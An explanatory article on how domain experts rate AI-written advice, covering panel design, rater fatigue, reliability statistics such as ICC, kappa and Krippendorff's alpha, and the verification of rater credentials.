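# Domain experts as raters of AI-written advice: panel design, fatigue and reliability

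## How experts are asked to judge AI-written text, and what reliability means

Expert evaluation of AI-written advice means having people with professional knowledge of a subject read a language model's answers and judge how good they are. Doctors judge replies to patients, therapists judge replies to people in distress, and in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) teachers, human-resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors judged everyday well-being advice. Researchers use experts because advice rarely comes with an answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but a reader needs some medical knowledge to notice that a fluent paragraph about blood thinners leaves out kidney function. A second language model can score the answers instead, but researchers usually check its scores against those of human experts, so the quality of the expert scores still matters.

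An expert rater is someone whom researchers recruit for their professional knowledge of the subject. Researchers should report how they verified that knowledge, because the label "expert" is only as trustworthy as that check. An item is one piece of text to judge, such as a reply to a request for advice.

Health care studies give a fair picture of common practice. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies from 2023 to July 2025 in which people scored models' answers. ("Reliability" in the title refers to the trustworthiness of the AI's answers, not agreement among raters.) Most panels were small, with five raters or fewer in 47 studies and only one or two in 22 of those. In 51 studies, every rater was a clinician from a single specialty. Five-point scales were common, and nearly as many teams wrote their own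 scoring guide. "Usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in another, and five studies did not define their criteria. The limitation reported most often in the studies was the subjectivity of the raters.

### From a list of questions to a headline

Suppose a team runs a typical study to find out whether a chatbot gives better advice than a professional. It collects 60 requests for advice and gets an answer to each from both the chatbot and a professional. Five experts then pick the better answer in each of the 60 pairs. The chatbot gets 180 of the 300 votes, and the team reports that experts preferred the AI in 60% of comparisons.

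A chatbot could do well on one set of questions and badly on another, depending on how the questions were chosen. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, tested five public chatbots on vascular disease and surgery. Two investigators searched clinical guidelines for decisions that matter to patients and rewrote them as plain-language questions. An expert review then found two gaps (smoking, and sudden loss of blood flow to a leg), and the team settled on its final 22 questions before putting any of them to a chatbot. Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, searched the web for patients' questions about emergency departments, found 238, and reduced them to 15. Questions drawn from guidelines reflect what doctors think patients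 should ask, while those found on the web are closer to what patients do ask, or what the people who write hospital web pages think they ask.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on another try. Zhong and colleagues kept the first complete reply to each question, which gave 110 items, and Gerhardinger and colleagues took one reply per question from each of three models, which gave 45. Because the experts judged only one reply per question from each model, their scores cannot show how much another reply would have differed.

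Blinding means hiding from raters where each item came from. Zhong and colleagues removed model names, branding and stray formatting symbols, but kept headings and lists so that raters could see how each answer was organised. They concede that a rater might still have recognised a model by its style. When raters compare human and AI answers, length and polish may reveal the source even more easily. Blinding can also be partial, as when a rater knows that an AI wrote an answer but not which model.

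Random order addresses a separate problem, position bias. If the chatbot's answer always appeared on the left, raters who tended to favour the left-hand text would seem to prefer the chatbot. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes this bias in automated judges. The remedy for both people and programs is to shuffle the positions so that the bias helps both sides equally. The sequence of items needs shuffling too, since otherwise raters might always read one source when they are most alert.

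Before scoring, some teams hold a calibration session, in which raters score practice items and discuss their differences. In the vascular study, two surgeons went through the definitions and some borderline examples, such as an answer that tells the patient to see a doctor without addressing the question. They then scored all 110 items independently, and a third, more senior surgeon settled the final scores. The paper's results are based on those final scores, but its main agreement statistics measure agreement between the first two surgeons.

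The last step is to turn the votes into a number. In the invented study, 180 votes out of 300 could mean that the chatbot won three to two on every one of the 60 requests, or that it won five to nil on 36 requests and lost five to nil on the other 24. Counting votes gives 60% in both cases, but counting the requests on which the chatbot won a majority gives 100% in the first case and 60% in the second. In the first case, the same three experts may also have chosen the chatbot every time while the other two never did, so the result would mostly reflect who happened to be on the panel. Telling these situations apart requires looking at how far the raters agreed, not just at the percentage.

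### Scales, rankings and pairwise choices

On an agreement scale, the rater reads a statement such as "this answer is complete" and marks a point, usually one of five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers call this a Likert scale, and often use the name for numbered quality grades as well. In a ranking, the rater puts several answers to the same request in order, while in a pairwise choice the rater picks the better of two. Gerhardinger and colleagues combined formats by having eight clinicians pick the best of three answers, grade each answer on a four-point scale, and then mark their agreement with statements about the completeness, empathy, clarity and length of all three answers together.

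Only a rating scale can show whether an answer is good, since a ranking of three dangerous answers still puts one first. But scores depend on the rater's habits, and one therapist's 3 is another's 5. Averaging the scores also assumes, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, that the step from "poor" to "fair" is as large as the step from "good" to "excellent". Pairwise comparison removes the effect of general leniency, because a generous rater is generous to both answers, but it takes more work. Five chatbots make ten pairs per question, so the 22 vascular questions would have needed 220 comparisons from each surgeon instead of 110 readings. A single ranking covers all ten pairs, but the rater has to keep five long texts in mind.

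The terms "single-pass" and "single-rated" are easy to confuse. In a single-pass evaluation, no rater judges the same item twice. A single-rated item is one that only one rater judges. If five experts each score the same 60 answers once, the evaluation is single-pass but has no single-rated items. If they instead split the 60 answers, twelve each, the evaluation is still single-pass, but every item is single-rated.

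### Reliability and its coefficients

Reliability is the consistency of ratings. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree on the scores or order of the same items. Within-rater consistency is how closely a rater's judgements match when they rate the same items again, such as a month later. Ratings can be reliable without being accurate. For example, five experts who all overrate long answers can agree closely with one another.

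For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Suppose every rater scores every item. The model behind the commonest version, which *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out, treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is how far the item stands above or below the average item, the rater effect is how generous the rater is, and the residual is whatever remains. Each of the three has a variance, and

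ICC(2,1) = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items when one rater does the scoring. If a study uses the mean of k raters, their quirks partly average out:

ICC(2,k) = item variance / (item variance + (rater variance + residual variance) / k)

Papers often report just "ICC" without saying which version they used, which matters because ICC(2,k) is always higher than ICC(2,1) for the same data when the values are positive. Some papers, including the vascular study, write ICC(A,1), where A stands for absolute agreement. A "consistency" version leaves the rater variance out of the denominator, so it ignores differences in how generously raters score. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing the versions side by side, because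 a consistency figure well above the agreement figure shows that some raters score systematically higher than others.

The step from one rater to many follows the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If a single rater has reliability r, the mean of k raters has reliability

R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If r = 0.25, three quarters of the variation in one rater's scores is error. With three raters the formula gives a reliability of 0.75 / 1.5, or 0.50, and with 12 it gives 3 / 3.75, or 0.80. The gains shrink quickly, since going from one rater to three raises reliability by 0.25 but adding nine more raises it by only 0.30. At the same r, a panel of two reaches 0.40 and a panel of five reaches 0.63. Most of the panels that Yang and colleagues counted had five raters or fewer. The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and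 make independent errors. Adding raters does not average out a prejudice that they all share.

When raters give labels ("safe", "unsafe") instead of numbers, the obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they agree. But two raters who both answer "safe" nearly every time will agree nearly every time by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Two raters who each call half the answers safe would agree on half of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

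There are several relatives. Weighted kappa, for ordered grades, treats a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2, and with squared distances as weights it estimates the ICC. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one over the number of labels, whatever the raters' habits. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

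Here, Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and any type of scale. It also works with missing data, which makes it useful when not every rater sees every item.

### Three kinds of noise

A coefficient shows how much of the variation is error, but not what kind of error. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who call unwanted variation in judgement "noise", divide it by source. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, tabulate the definitions. Level noise is variation in how lenient raters are in general. Pattern noise is variation in how they react to particular items: a counsellor who dislikes any advice to confront a relative marks down those answers and no others. Occasion noise comes from the moment of rating, from tiredness or hurry.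 Kahneman and his co-authors file occasion noise under pattern noise, so that, in the form *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives,

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Studies of raters are clearer when they use "pattern noise" only for the part that would recur if the rater saw the item again, and count occasion noise separately.

Suppose four experts give an answer a 4 and a fifth gives it a 2. Her other scores are in line with everyone else's, so she is not generally a harsher rater. She may have a settled objection to the answer, or she may have skimmed it. In a single-pass evaluation, each expert scores each answer only once, and that score combines her settled view with her passing mood, so no statistic can distinguish the two explanations. Adding more experts would not help, so the same expert has to rate the answer again.

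| Design | What the scores can separate |
|---|---|
| One rater per item, one score | Level noise, if each rater scores many items and chance decides who gets which. Real differences between items, pattern noise and occasion noise stay mixed |
| Several raters per item, one score each | Real differences between items, and level noise. Pattern and occasion noise stay mixed |
| Several raters per item, who score some items again later | All four |

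A large dataset does not necessarily separate the types of noise. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) traced 2.4% of the variance in 60,896 physician judgements to level noise, but the 81.8% their model left unexplained mixes pattern noise, occasion noise and real differences between cases.

### When nearly all the scores are alike

All these coefficients compare the variance between items with the variance from raters and residual error. If the items barely differ, the coefficient is low however careful the raters are. Suppose the item variance is 1.0 and the rater and residual variances add up to 1.0, so that ICC(2,1) is 0.50. If the same raters, with the same errors, then score a batch of answers that are nearly all good, the item variance might fall to 0.1 and the ICC to 0.1 / 1.1, or 0.09. This is the restricted-range problem, and it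 should get worse as models improve and bad answers become rare.

The vascular study shows how kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. The surgeons scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for its agreement with clinical guidelines, and 107 of the 110 answers ended up with a 2. Before the senior surgeon's rulings, the two raters agreed exactly on 98.2% of the items, but weighted kappa was only 0.491, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 1. The published figures are consistent with each surgeon marking down two answers, one of which was the same for both. In that case, each gave top marks to 108 of 110 answers, so chance alone predicts 96.43% agreement, and kappa is (0.9818 − 0.9643) / (1 − 0.9643), or 0.49. Without the one shared answer, exact agreement would still be 98.2%, but kappa would fall to −0.01. The raters were not careless, since the same two surgeons reached an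 ICC of 0.940 on DISCERN, a quality questionnaire with totals from 16 to 80, where the answers' scores were more spread out.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it also occurs outside medicine. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters agreed on 98 of 100 items, but kappa was 0.00 because one of them had answered yes every time. When one rater always gives the same answer, kappa is zero, or undefined if the other rater always gives that answer too. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on the automatic extraction of legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for a criterion on which every pair of scores was within one point, and at least 0.85 for a count whose values were well spread.

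*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends Gwet's AC1 as a coefficient less sensitive to this kind of imbalance. On the reconstructed vascular counts, AC1 is about 0.98. This shows that the surgeons agreed, but not that they would have recognised a bad answer, because they saw hardly any.

The emergency-care study is harder to interpret. The eight clinicians mostly approved of the answers, choosing "agree" or "strongly agree" in 65% (completeness) to 79% (clarity) of ratings. The ICCs were 0.021 for completeness, 0.054 for length, −0.175 for empathy and −0.180 for clarity. An ICC estimates a share of variance, which cannot itself be negative, but the estimate falls below zero when the items' average scores differ by less than the raters' scatter alone would produce. Gerhardinger and colleagues suggest that the clinicians understood words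 like "empathy" differently, and warn that so few raters make the estimates unstable. They may well be right, but a narrow range of scores probably also contributed, since the clinicians gave one score to three models' answers together, which blends a good answer with a weaker one and leaves little difference between items.

In the vascular case, almost every score was identical. Here, between a fifth and a third of the ratings fell short of "agree", so the scores did vary, but the variation hardly followed the questions. The approval figures still describe what the eight clinicians thought overall, but claims about individual questions have weaker support. The paper singles out three questions whose answers the clinicians found especially complete. It does not specify the form of ICC, but even if 0.021 is the single-rater figure, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of all eight clinicians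 a reliability of only about 0.15.

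## Many experts with few items each, or a small trained panel with many

A research team that can pay for a thousand or so expert judgements has two obvious options. It can recruit well over a hundred people for a few minutes' work each, or it can train half a dozen on a detailed scoring guide and have them work much longer. Researchers who choose the wide panel mostly want to know which advice people with relevant experience prefer. Those who choose the trained panel usually want to know whether an answer meets a standard, such as whether a chatbot asked a suicidal user if they were safe. Many studies, though, only test which model gives better advice, and either design could work for those.

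### 161 raters with two posts each

*When AI Gives Advice* is a good example of the wide panel. Its questions came from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum with over two million members where people ask for help with self-discipline. The researchers started with the top 1,000 posts asking for advice between April 2022 and April 2024, removed distressing posts and those with unusable comments, and drew 50 at random from the remaining 300. Each post had four replies. Two were Reddit comments from that thread, one with the highest vote score and one at the 90th percentile. GPT-4o and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote the other two. The researchers gave both models the same prompt, with instructions to sound like ordinary Reddit commenters and avoid bullet points.

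The 161 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. They said they worked as teachers, human-resources staff, career coaches, therapists, nutritionists, personal trainers or in similar jobs. The researchers call them experts but concede that "they may not technically be".

Each rater read two posts and judged the four replies to each without knowing who wrote them. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether each reply was likely to be effective, clear and thorough, supportive, tailored to the person, and more concerned with pleasing than with objective guidance. They also rated whether they would seek advice from the commenter again. They suggested one change to each reply, then ranked the four replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by likely benefit if the person followed the advice for a few months. The median rater took about 21 minutes.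 At $8 an hour, pay for the whole panel came to roughly $450.

The raters preferred both models to both human commenters, and the gap in the rankings was wider for long-term benefit than for overall effectiveness. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every statement, but the rankings do not support the abstract's stronger claim that it beat GPT-5 "on all metrics except sycophancy". The two models were practically level for overall effectiveness (t = −0.46, p ≈ 0.65). GPT-4o ranked higher for long-term benefit, but not significantly (t = 1.78, p ≈ 0.08).

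The main study's average ratings appear only as bars in a chart, but a smaller follow-up gives exact numbers. To check that GPT-4o had not memorised old Reddit threads, three of the co-authors rated replies to 20 posts from November 2025, after its training data ended. GPT-4o averaged 5.98 for effectiveness against 4.73 for the top Reddit comment, and 6.35 against 4.62 for clarity. It also scored 5.03 against 3.45 for pleasing over objective guidance, where a higher score is worse. The researchers add that the main study showed the same pattern, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the models did better on every dimension. The follow-up helps address the concern about memorisation, but it is weaker evidence of what other people like because all three raters had worked on the original study.

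Blinding was probably weak too. In one published example, a 31-year-old with no job and no friends asks how to fix his life. The top Reddit comment is one sentence, without capitals, suggesting he become a fitness instructor, while GPT-4o's reply is a numbered list with bold headings, despite its instructions. At the end of the session, raters flagged the models' replies as AI-written far more often than the human ones, though they also flagged about one human comment in five.

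A second study tested the panel's suggested changes. For 25 of the posts, GPT-5 edited both the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's reply. It made two versions of each, one by finding and fixing gaps itself and the other by following the panel's suggestions. Another 49 raters, recruited in the same way, judged responses to two posts each. They ranked the Reddit comments that GPT-5 had edited by itself best overall, but ranked the GPT-4o replies edited that way first for long-term benefit. Reddit comments edited to follow the panel's suggestions came last on both measures.

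That result is weak evidence against expert feedback because the edited comments differed so much in length. The prompt for expert-guided edits kept them within 15% of the original length, so those Reddit comments averaged 120 words, against 113 in the originals. The comments that GPT-5 edited freely averaged 317. Raters may have liked the extra content or just the extra length. The change at the top of the rankings between the two questions could also be chance, since each reply had about four ratings and the rankings weren't tested for significance.

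### Why spread the work so thinly

Having many experts rate a few items each suits questions about averages. The main study produced 322 side-by-side comparisons of the same four sources, and one rater's carelessness or odd taste could affect only two of those comparisons. On a six-person panel, one member's preference for long answers would affect a sixth of the data.

Each reply received about 6.4 ratings, which may be too few to trust the score of any single reply. If one rater's reliability is 0.25, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of six ratings a reliability of 0.67. But comparing sources doesn't require precise scores for individual replies, because independent errors largely cancel out over 50 posts.

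Short sessions also leave little time for raters to tire, and people with full-time jobs can fit them in. Advice about discipline is partly a matter of taste, so a personal trainer and a human-resources manager may want different things from it without either being wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call a design like this descriptive because researchers ask people for their own views and treat the spread as a finding. In a prescriptive design, researchers write down one view and ask everyone to apply it. They warn that a representative picture of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. Six ratings per reply can show roughly what the group thinks on average, but not how opinion divides over a particular reply.

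*When AI Gives Advice* acknowledges the main drawback of its design, which is that two posts per person limit "per-rater calibration". A rater scores the first reply with no practice and no idea how good or bad the others will be. Someone who gives all eight replies a 6 or 7 might be generous or might have been given two posts with good replies, and eight scores are too few to tell which. The paper recommends giving each rater more items in future, in balanced blocks that would show the effects of order and practice.

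### What the analysis leaves out

The statistical analysis does not make full use of the design. The researchers modelled the ratings with terms for the source of the reply and the rater's previous use of language models, plus a random intercept for each post to allow for replies to some posts scoring higher overall. They describe no such allowance for raters, so the model seems to treat eight scores from one person as scores from eight different people.

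The omission can make tests of the differences between sources either too cautious or too confident. Every rater scored all four sources, so a rater's generosity cancels out of the difference, and leaving it in the residual error makes the test too cautious, if anything. But a rater who likes the way chatbots write will like it in both posts, and counting that as two independent opinions makes the test too confident. This probably does not matter for a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and the Reddit comments, but it might for the small gap between the two models.

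The evidence for an effect of prior experience with language models is weaker. The researchers found that experience slightly raised clarity ratings, by 0.13 points with a standard error of 0.06. Experience varies between raters, not within them, so differences in leniency do not cancel out. If these differences accounted for a fifth of the leftover variation, the standard error would grow to about 0.09 and the result would no longer be significant. Clarity was also the only one of six statements to show such an effect, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests, though they did say in advance that they would treat their comparisons between sources as exploratory.

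The ranking tests have 160 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of raters, so the researchers must have averaged each person's rankings and run the tests across raters, although their methods section describes the calculation as "per post". A test across raters shows whether another 161 raters would probably agree about these 50 posts. A test across posts, with 49 degrees of freedom, would show whether the result is likely to hold for other requests for advice, which readers choosing a chatbot would also want to know.

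Neither the main text nor the appendices contain a reliability coefficient. The researchers could have calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the main study, and an ICC would have been easy to calculate for the follow-up, where the same three people rated every reply. They list reliability testing of their statements as future work and have released the data, so someone else could do it. The study shows the averages differ, but not whether two teachers who read the same reply would give it similar scores.

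Even careful raters might get a low reliability coefficient for GPT-4o's replies because of the restricted-range problem. The standard errors in the follow-up imply that GPT-4o's effectiveness scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the top Reddit comments.

### Six clinicians and ninety conversations

The case for a trained panel is strongest where a wrong answer could kill someone. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. A language model does the scoring, and before the researchers could check its scores against clinicians' scores, they had to find out whether the clinicians agreed with each other.

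The six raters all worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the test. Two were clinical psychologists and four were counsellors or family therapists, with between 8 and 21 years of experience. Together they rated 90 simulated conversations, each up to 20 turns or 4,000 words long, in which a chatbot talked to another language model playing the user. One psychologist and two of the other clinicians rated each conversation independently, an average of 45 conversations per rater.

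The clinicians filled in a 30-item form about specific behaviours rather than giving overall impressions. Their answers produced a verdict on each of five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot confirmed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. The possible verdicts were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant", and the worst behaviour on a dimension determined its verdict. The clinicians trained and calibrated on the form before they started. After each batch of 30 conversations, the team calculated their agreement and gave them general feedback.

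Krippendorff's alpha came to 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers had set 0.70 as their minimum.

A shared rubric also makes the scores specific. On the "confirms risk" dimension, 144 of the 270 ratings were "high potential for harm" because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, a failure that a developer can fix. An average of 5.2 out of 7 for helpfulness would be much less useful to the developer, and a warm, well-written reply might score highly even if it never checked whether the user was at risk.

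Another advantage is that, with 45 conversations from each clinician, a team can see who is strict or lenient and check for rater drift. Cumulative agreement (alpha) was 0.81 after the first batch, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three. If alpha behaved like an ordinary average, which it only roughly does, the second and third batches would each have been around 0.75. Bentley and colleagues conclude that agreement did not change meaningfully, but say they do not know what would have happened without the feedback.

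The slight fall in agreement is hard to interpret because each batch came from a different chatbot. The clinicians agreed most about GPT-4o, and in practice sessions, longer, more complicated replies had seemed harder to rate consistently. The fall could therefore reflect rater fatigue, longer and more complicated replies, or chance. Alpha could also have stayed the same if all six clinicians had become more lenient together, so it can't rule out shared drift. Repeating a few conversations from the first batch in the third would have tested for this drift and measured each clinician's within-rater consistency.

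Training did not remove serious disagreements. In the most common conflict (63 of 229 conflicting pairs), one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". The researchers attribute this to the rubric's structure, in which a different answer to a single item can reverse the overall verdict.

### What a trained panel costs

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they built the panel for *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. "Cognitive atrophy" is their name for a pattern in which a chatbot takes over the user's coping and decision-making instead of supporting it. Three clinical experts wrote a manual with 20 attributes to score, such as how directive a reply is and whether its empathy is accurate. Seven graduate trainees in clinical programmes then learned to apply it.

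The trainees scored a set of practice items, discussed their disagreements at a calibration workshop, and then scored a second set. The three experts scored the same items to provide the correct answers. For the six trainees who stayed on the panel, the average match with the experts rose from 74.2% to 78.8%. The seventh trainee's match fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the team left this reviewer out of the final panel.

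All this took 218 hours and cost $10,528. Writing the manual and training the reviewers took 55 hours and $4,000 of that. The main rating phase cost about $40 an hour, five times the rate for the Prolific panel.

For that money the team got 4,924 judgements of 4,100 replies, so at least about 80% of the replies had only one rater. For those replies, the evidence of reliability comes from the calibration exercise, and any quirk in the reviewer's reading directly affects the score. The team does know how its reviewers lean. One scored 0.11 points higher than the experts on average, and another 0.12 lower. A Prolific rater who saw two posts provides too little data to estimate this with any confidence.

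| Study | Raters | Average load per rater | Ratings per item | Guidance | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Gives Advice*, main study | 161 people in advice-giving jobs | 8 replies | About 6.4 | Six short statements and two ranking questions | None |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians | 45 conversations | 3 | 30-item form, training, feedback between batches | Alpha 0.77 |
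| Badawi and colleagues | 6 graduate trainees | About 820 replies | 1 for most | 20-attribute manual and a workshop | 78.8% match with the experts |

### Better judgement or more conformity?

The 4.6-point gain is weaker evidence for training than it looks. It leaves out the reviewer who got worse, and with all seven the gain is 3.8 points. The two rounds used different practice items, so the second set may have been easier. There was also no comparison group that skipped the workshop. The two reviewers who started lowest, at 68.3% and 70.8%, each gained 7.8 points, while the one who started highest, at 81.2%, gained 1.6. The workshop may have helped the lowest scorers most, but chance tends to produce the same pattern, because people who do unusually badly once usually do better the next time.

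The three experts who wrote the manual also supplied the correct answers, so a higher match means that the reviewers had learned what the experts meant by the manual. Reviewers need that shared understanding, because if seven people read "directive" in seven ways, their scores are useless. But a higher match does not show that the manual identifies replies that are bad for users. Badawi and colleagues report that the experts' answer was the reviewers' most common answer, or tied for it, in 84.1% of cases, and take this as a sign that the experts' views were not eccentric. The reviewers had trained on the experts' manual, though, so they would probably have agreed with the experts even if those views were eccentric.

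Dropping a reviewer raises a similar problem. After the first round, another reviewer scored lower than the one the team later dropped, matching the experts on only 68.3% of items, but stayed on and reached 76.1%. The team was right to wait for a second round, when the dropped reviewer was seven points below anyone else. The match rate doesn't show why, however. A careless reviewer and one who sincerely disagrees with the manual about reassurance could both end up at 69%, and only having them rate the same replies again would tell them apart. The decision had little effect on the headline figure, since keeping the seventh reviewer would have lowered the average match from 78.8% to 77.4%.

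Wide panels also exclude people, but usually for rushing. The plan for the Prolific study was to drop anyone who spent under 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens. This kind of rule can miss careless people who work slowly, but it doesn't remove anyone for having an unusual opinion.

The best evidence on the effect of written rules comes from a different task. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal view, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.20. The second applied detailed guidelines, and kappa was 0.78. The third had the same question as the second but only a short definition of hate speech, and kappa was 0.15. The raters were not experts and the posts were not advice, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the higher agreement to anything except the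 guidelines. The experiment could not show whether the guidelines also made the labels correct, and the researchers do not claim it did, since a prescriptive design aims to get everyone to apply one view.

Raters in the third group had a definition and still seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. The same could happen on an expert panel given a one-line definition of "helpful" or "safe", so the study may look prescriptive while collecting personal views.

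The history of VERA-MH is consistent with this. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier round in which 15 clinicians with little training rated 75 conversations using an older rubric. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation the same rating 43% of the time, when chance alone would have produced agreement between 33% and 44% of the time, given how often they used each verdict.

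In the later study, Bentley and colleagues reported 25% disagreement, meaning the share of verdicts on which at least one of three clinicians differed. Counted in pairs, as in the earlier round, disagreement fell from 57% to 17% (229 of 1,350). The team had also rewritten the rubric, changed the conversations and used fewer raters, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from training. The researchers warn that raters from one employer may agree more than clinicians in general would, because they share its procedures and habits.

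One result suggests that much of the agreement came from the rubric. Four language models scored the same conversations with the same rubric, and their agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. Adding GPT-4o to the panel as an extra rater barely changed overall agreement, from 0.77 to 0.76. The models may have learned a good deal of clinical judgement. But checking whether a chatbot gave a valid crisis number requires no clinical training, and if the rubric consists of such questions, most of the expertise may have been needed to write it rather than to apply it. Giving the rubric to careful people with no clinical background would help to show which explanation is right.

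On this evidence, detailed rules clearly increase agreement, and training probably helps people apply them. It is still unclear whether either improves judgement. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would randomly assign clinicians to training or no training, then ask both groups to find serious errors that other experts had planted in realistic replies.

### What the choice depends on

Several factual questions would help a team to choose between the designs:

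- Do people in different jobs reach different verdicts? If teachers and human-resources staff rank replies much as therapists do, a wide panel is a bargain. If they don't, adding more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing.
- Can raters keep up their standards over 45 long conversations, or 800 replies? If their attention fades, a small panel loses much of what it gained from training.
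- When two experts disagree, would each of them give the same answer again? If so, training may be overriding a real difference of opinion. If not, it may be removing noise.
- How precise does each score need to be? Comparing two chatbots on average takes far fewer ratings per reply than deciding whether one particular reply is safe.
- Can anyone define the quality well enough to write rules for it? In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), on emotional support from chatbots, two experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 for how well replies soothed the user but only 0.40 for a quality called "Endorse". They were the same two people rating the same 60 items, so a single study may need rules for some qualities and a wide range of opinions for others.
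- Do the scores from either kind of panel predict what happens to people who take the advice? Neither the Prolific study nor the two trained panels followed anyone who did.

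## Who counts as an expert, and whether expertise changes the verdict

The 161 Prolific raters in *When AI Gives Advice* qualified by reporting their occupation. For a test of how well models do professional work, OpenAI screened its experts with a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Such strict checks take time and money, and they improve a study only if qualified people judge differently from everyone else.

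### Taking people at their word

Prolific encourages members to answer questions about themselves, including their skills, and researchers can use the answers to decide who may join a study. The best evidence on how far to trust such answers comes from software, where researchers can test the skill directly. Reid, Wagner and colleagues (*Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, 2022) looked for people who could program in Node.js, which runs JavaScript code. They opened a screening survey to members who had told Prolific they could program, and got 680 responses. A third contradicted their earlier answers to Prolific. Of those left after the researchers removed these people and a few careless respondents, 206 said they programmed in Node.js. Only 55 of the 206, or 27%, got all the knowledge questions right.

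Some of the other 151 may have been competent programmers who made one mistake in a hurry, since the survey paid £0.35 and one question required them to run code on their own computer. Others may have falsely claimed skills because the recruitment notice listed them. Reid and colleagues put the skills they wanted in the study's description because participants cannot see which filters a researcher has set. A study that filters on occupation without advertising it should attract fewer impostors, although some participants will have changed jobs since they filled in their profiles.

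A knowledge test is the obvious remedy. Danilova, Naiakshina and Horstmann (2021), in *Do you really code?*, developed questions that programmers could answer quickly and other people mostly could not, and Reid and colleagues borrowed six of them. Chatbots have since made such questions much less useful. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) switched to free-text questions about programming tasks because people who could not program could now get a chatbot to answer the usual ones. But chatbots write free text too, so the switch probably helped only briefly. For many kinds of advice, nobody could write such a test at all. A researcher can ask a nurse about drug doses, but it is hard to think of a question that every good life coach could answer and other people couldn't.

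Sometimes the company that supplies the panel is the source of the fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a guilty plea from Ryan Stoudt, who had worked for two market research firms, Op4G and Slice. From 2014, the conspirators recruited people they called "ants", who took a nominal fee to pose as genuine survey respondents. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that David Victorson, a Northwestern University psychologist who had just used Op4G for a survey about meditation, learned of the indictments while preparing papers for submission. There is no sign that the ants posed as doctors or therapists in particular, but a researcher who recruits 200 nurses through a panel company usually can't see who fills in the forms.

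### Checking the credential

Platforms now sell verification as a separate service. *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare* (Denison, 2026), a marketing article from Prolific, advertises more than 20,000 doctors, nurses and other health professionals. The company says it admits them by invitation only and checks their credentials against official registers, such as that of Britain's General Medical Council. Fewer than one applicant in seven reaches that check. Prolific's ordinary filters rely on what members say about themselves, so researchers who recruit doctors there need to specify which service they used.

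A register can show that a named person is a qualified doctor, but not that the same person is doing the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook and WhatsApp buying, selling and renting verified accounts for AI-training work. Most of the offers were for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, but some were for Prolific. One man in Kenya said he worked through a Canadian's account and got half the pay. Some offers were scams, and the reporters paid $100 for an account that never arrived. Outlier replied that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification, monitors behaviour and investigates suspicious accounts. The investigation did not cover accounts with verified medical credentials, which may be harder to rent out.

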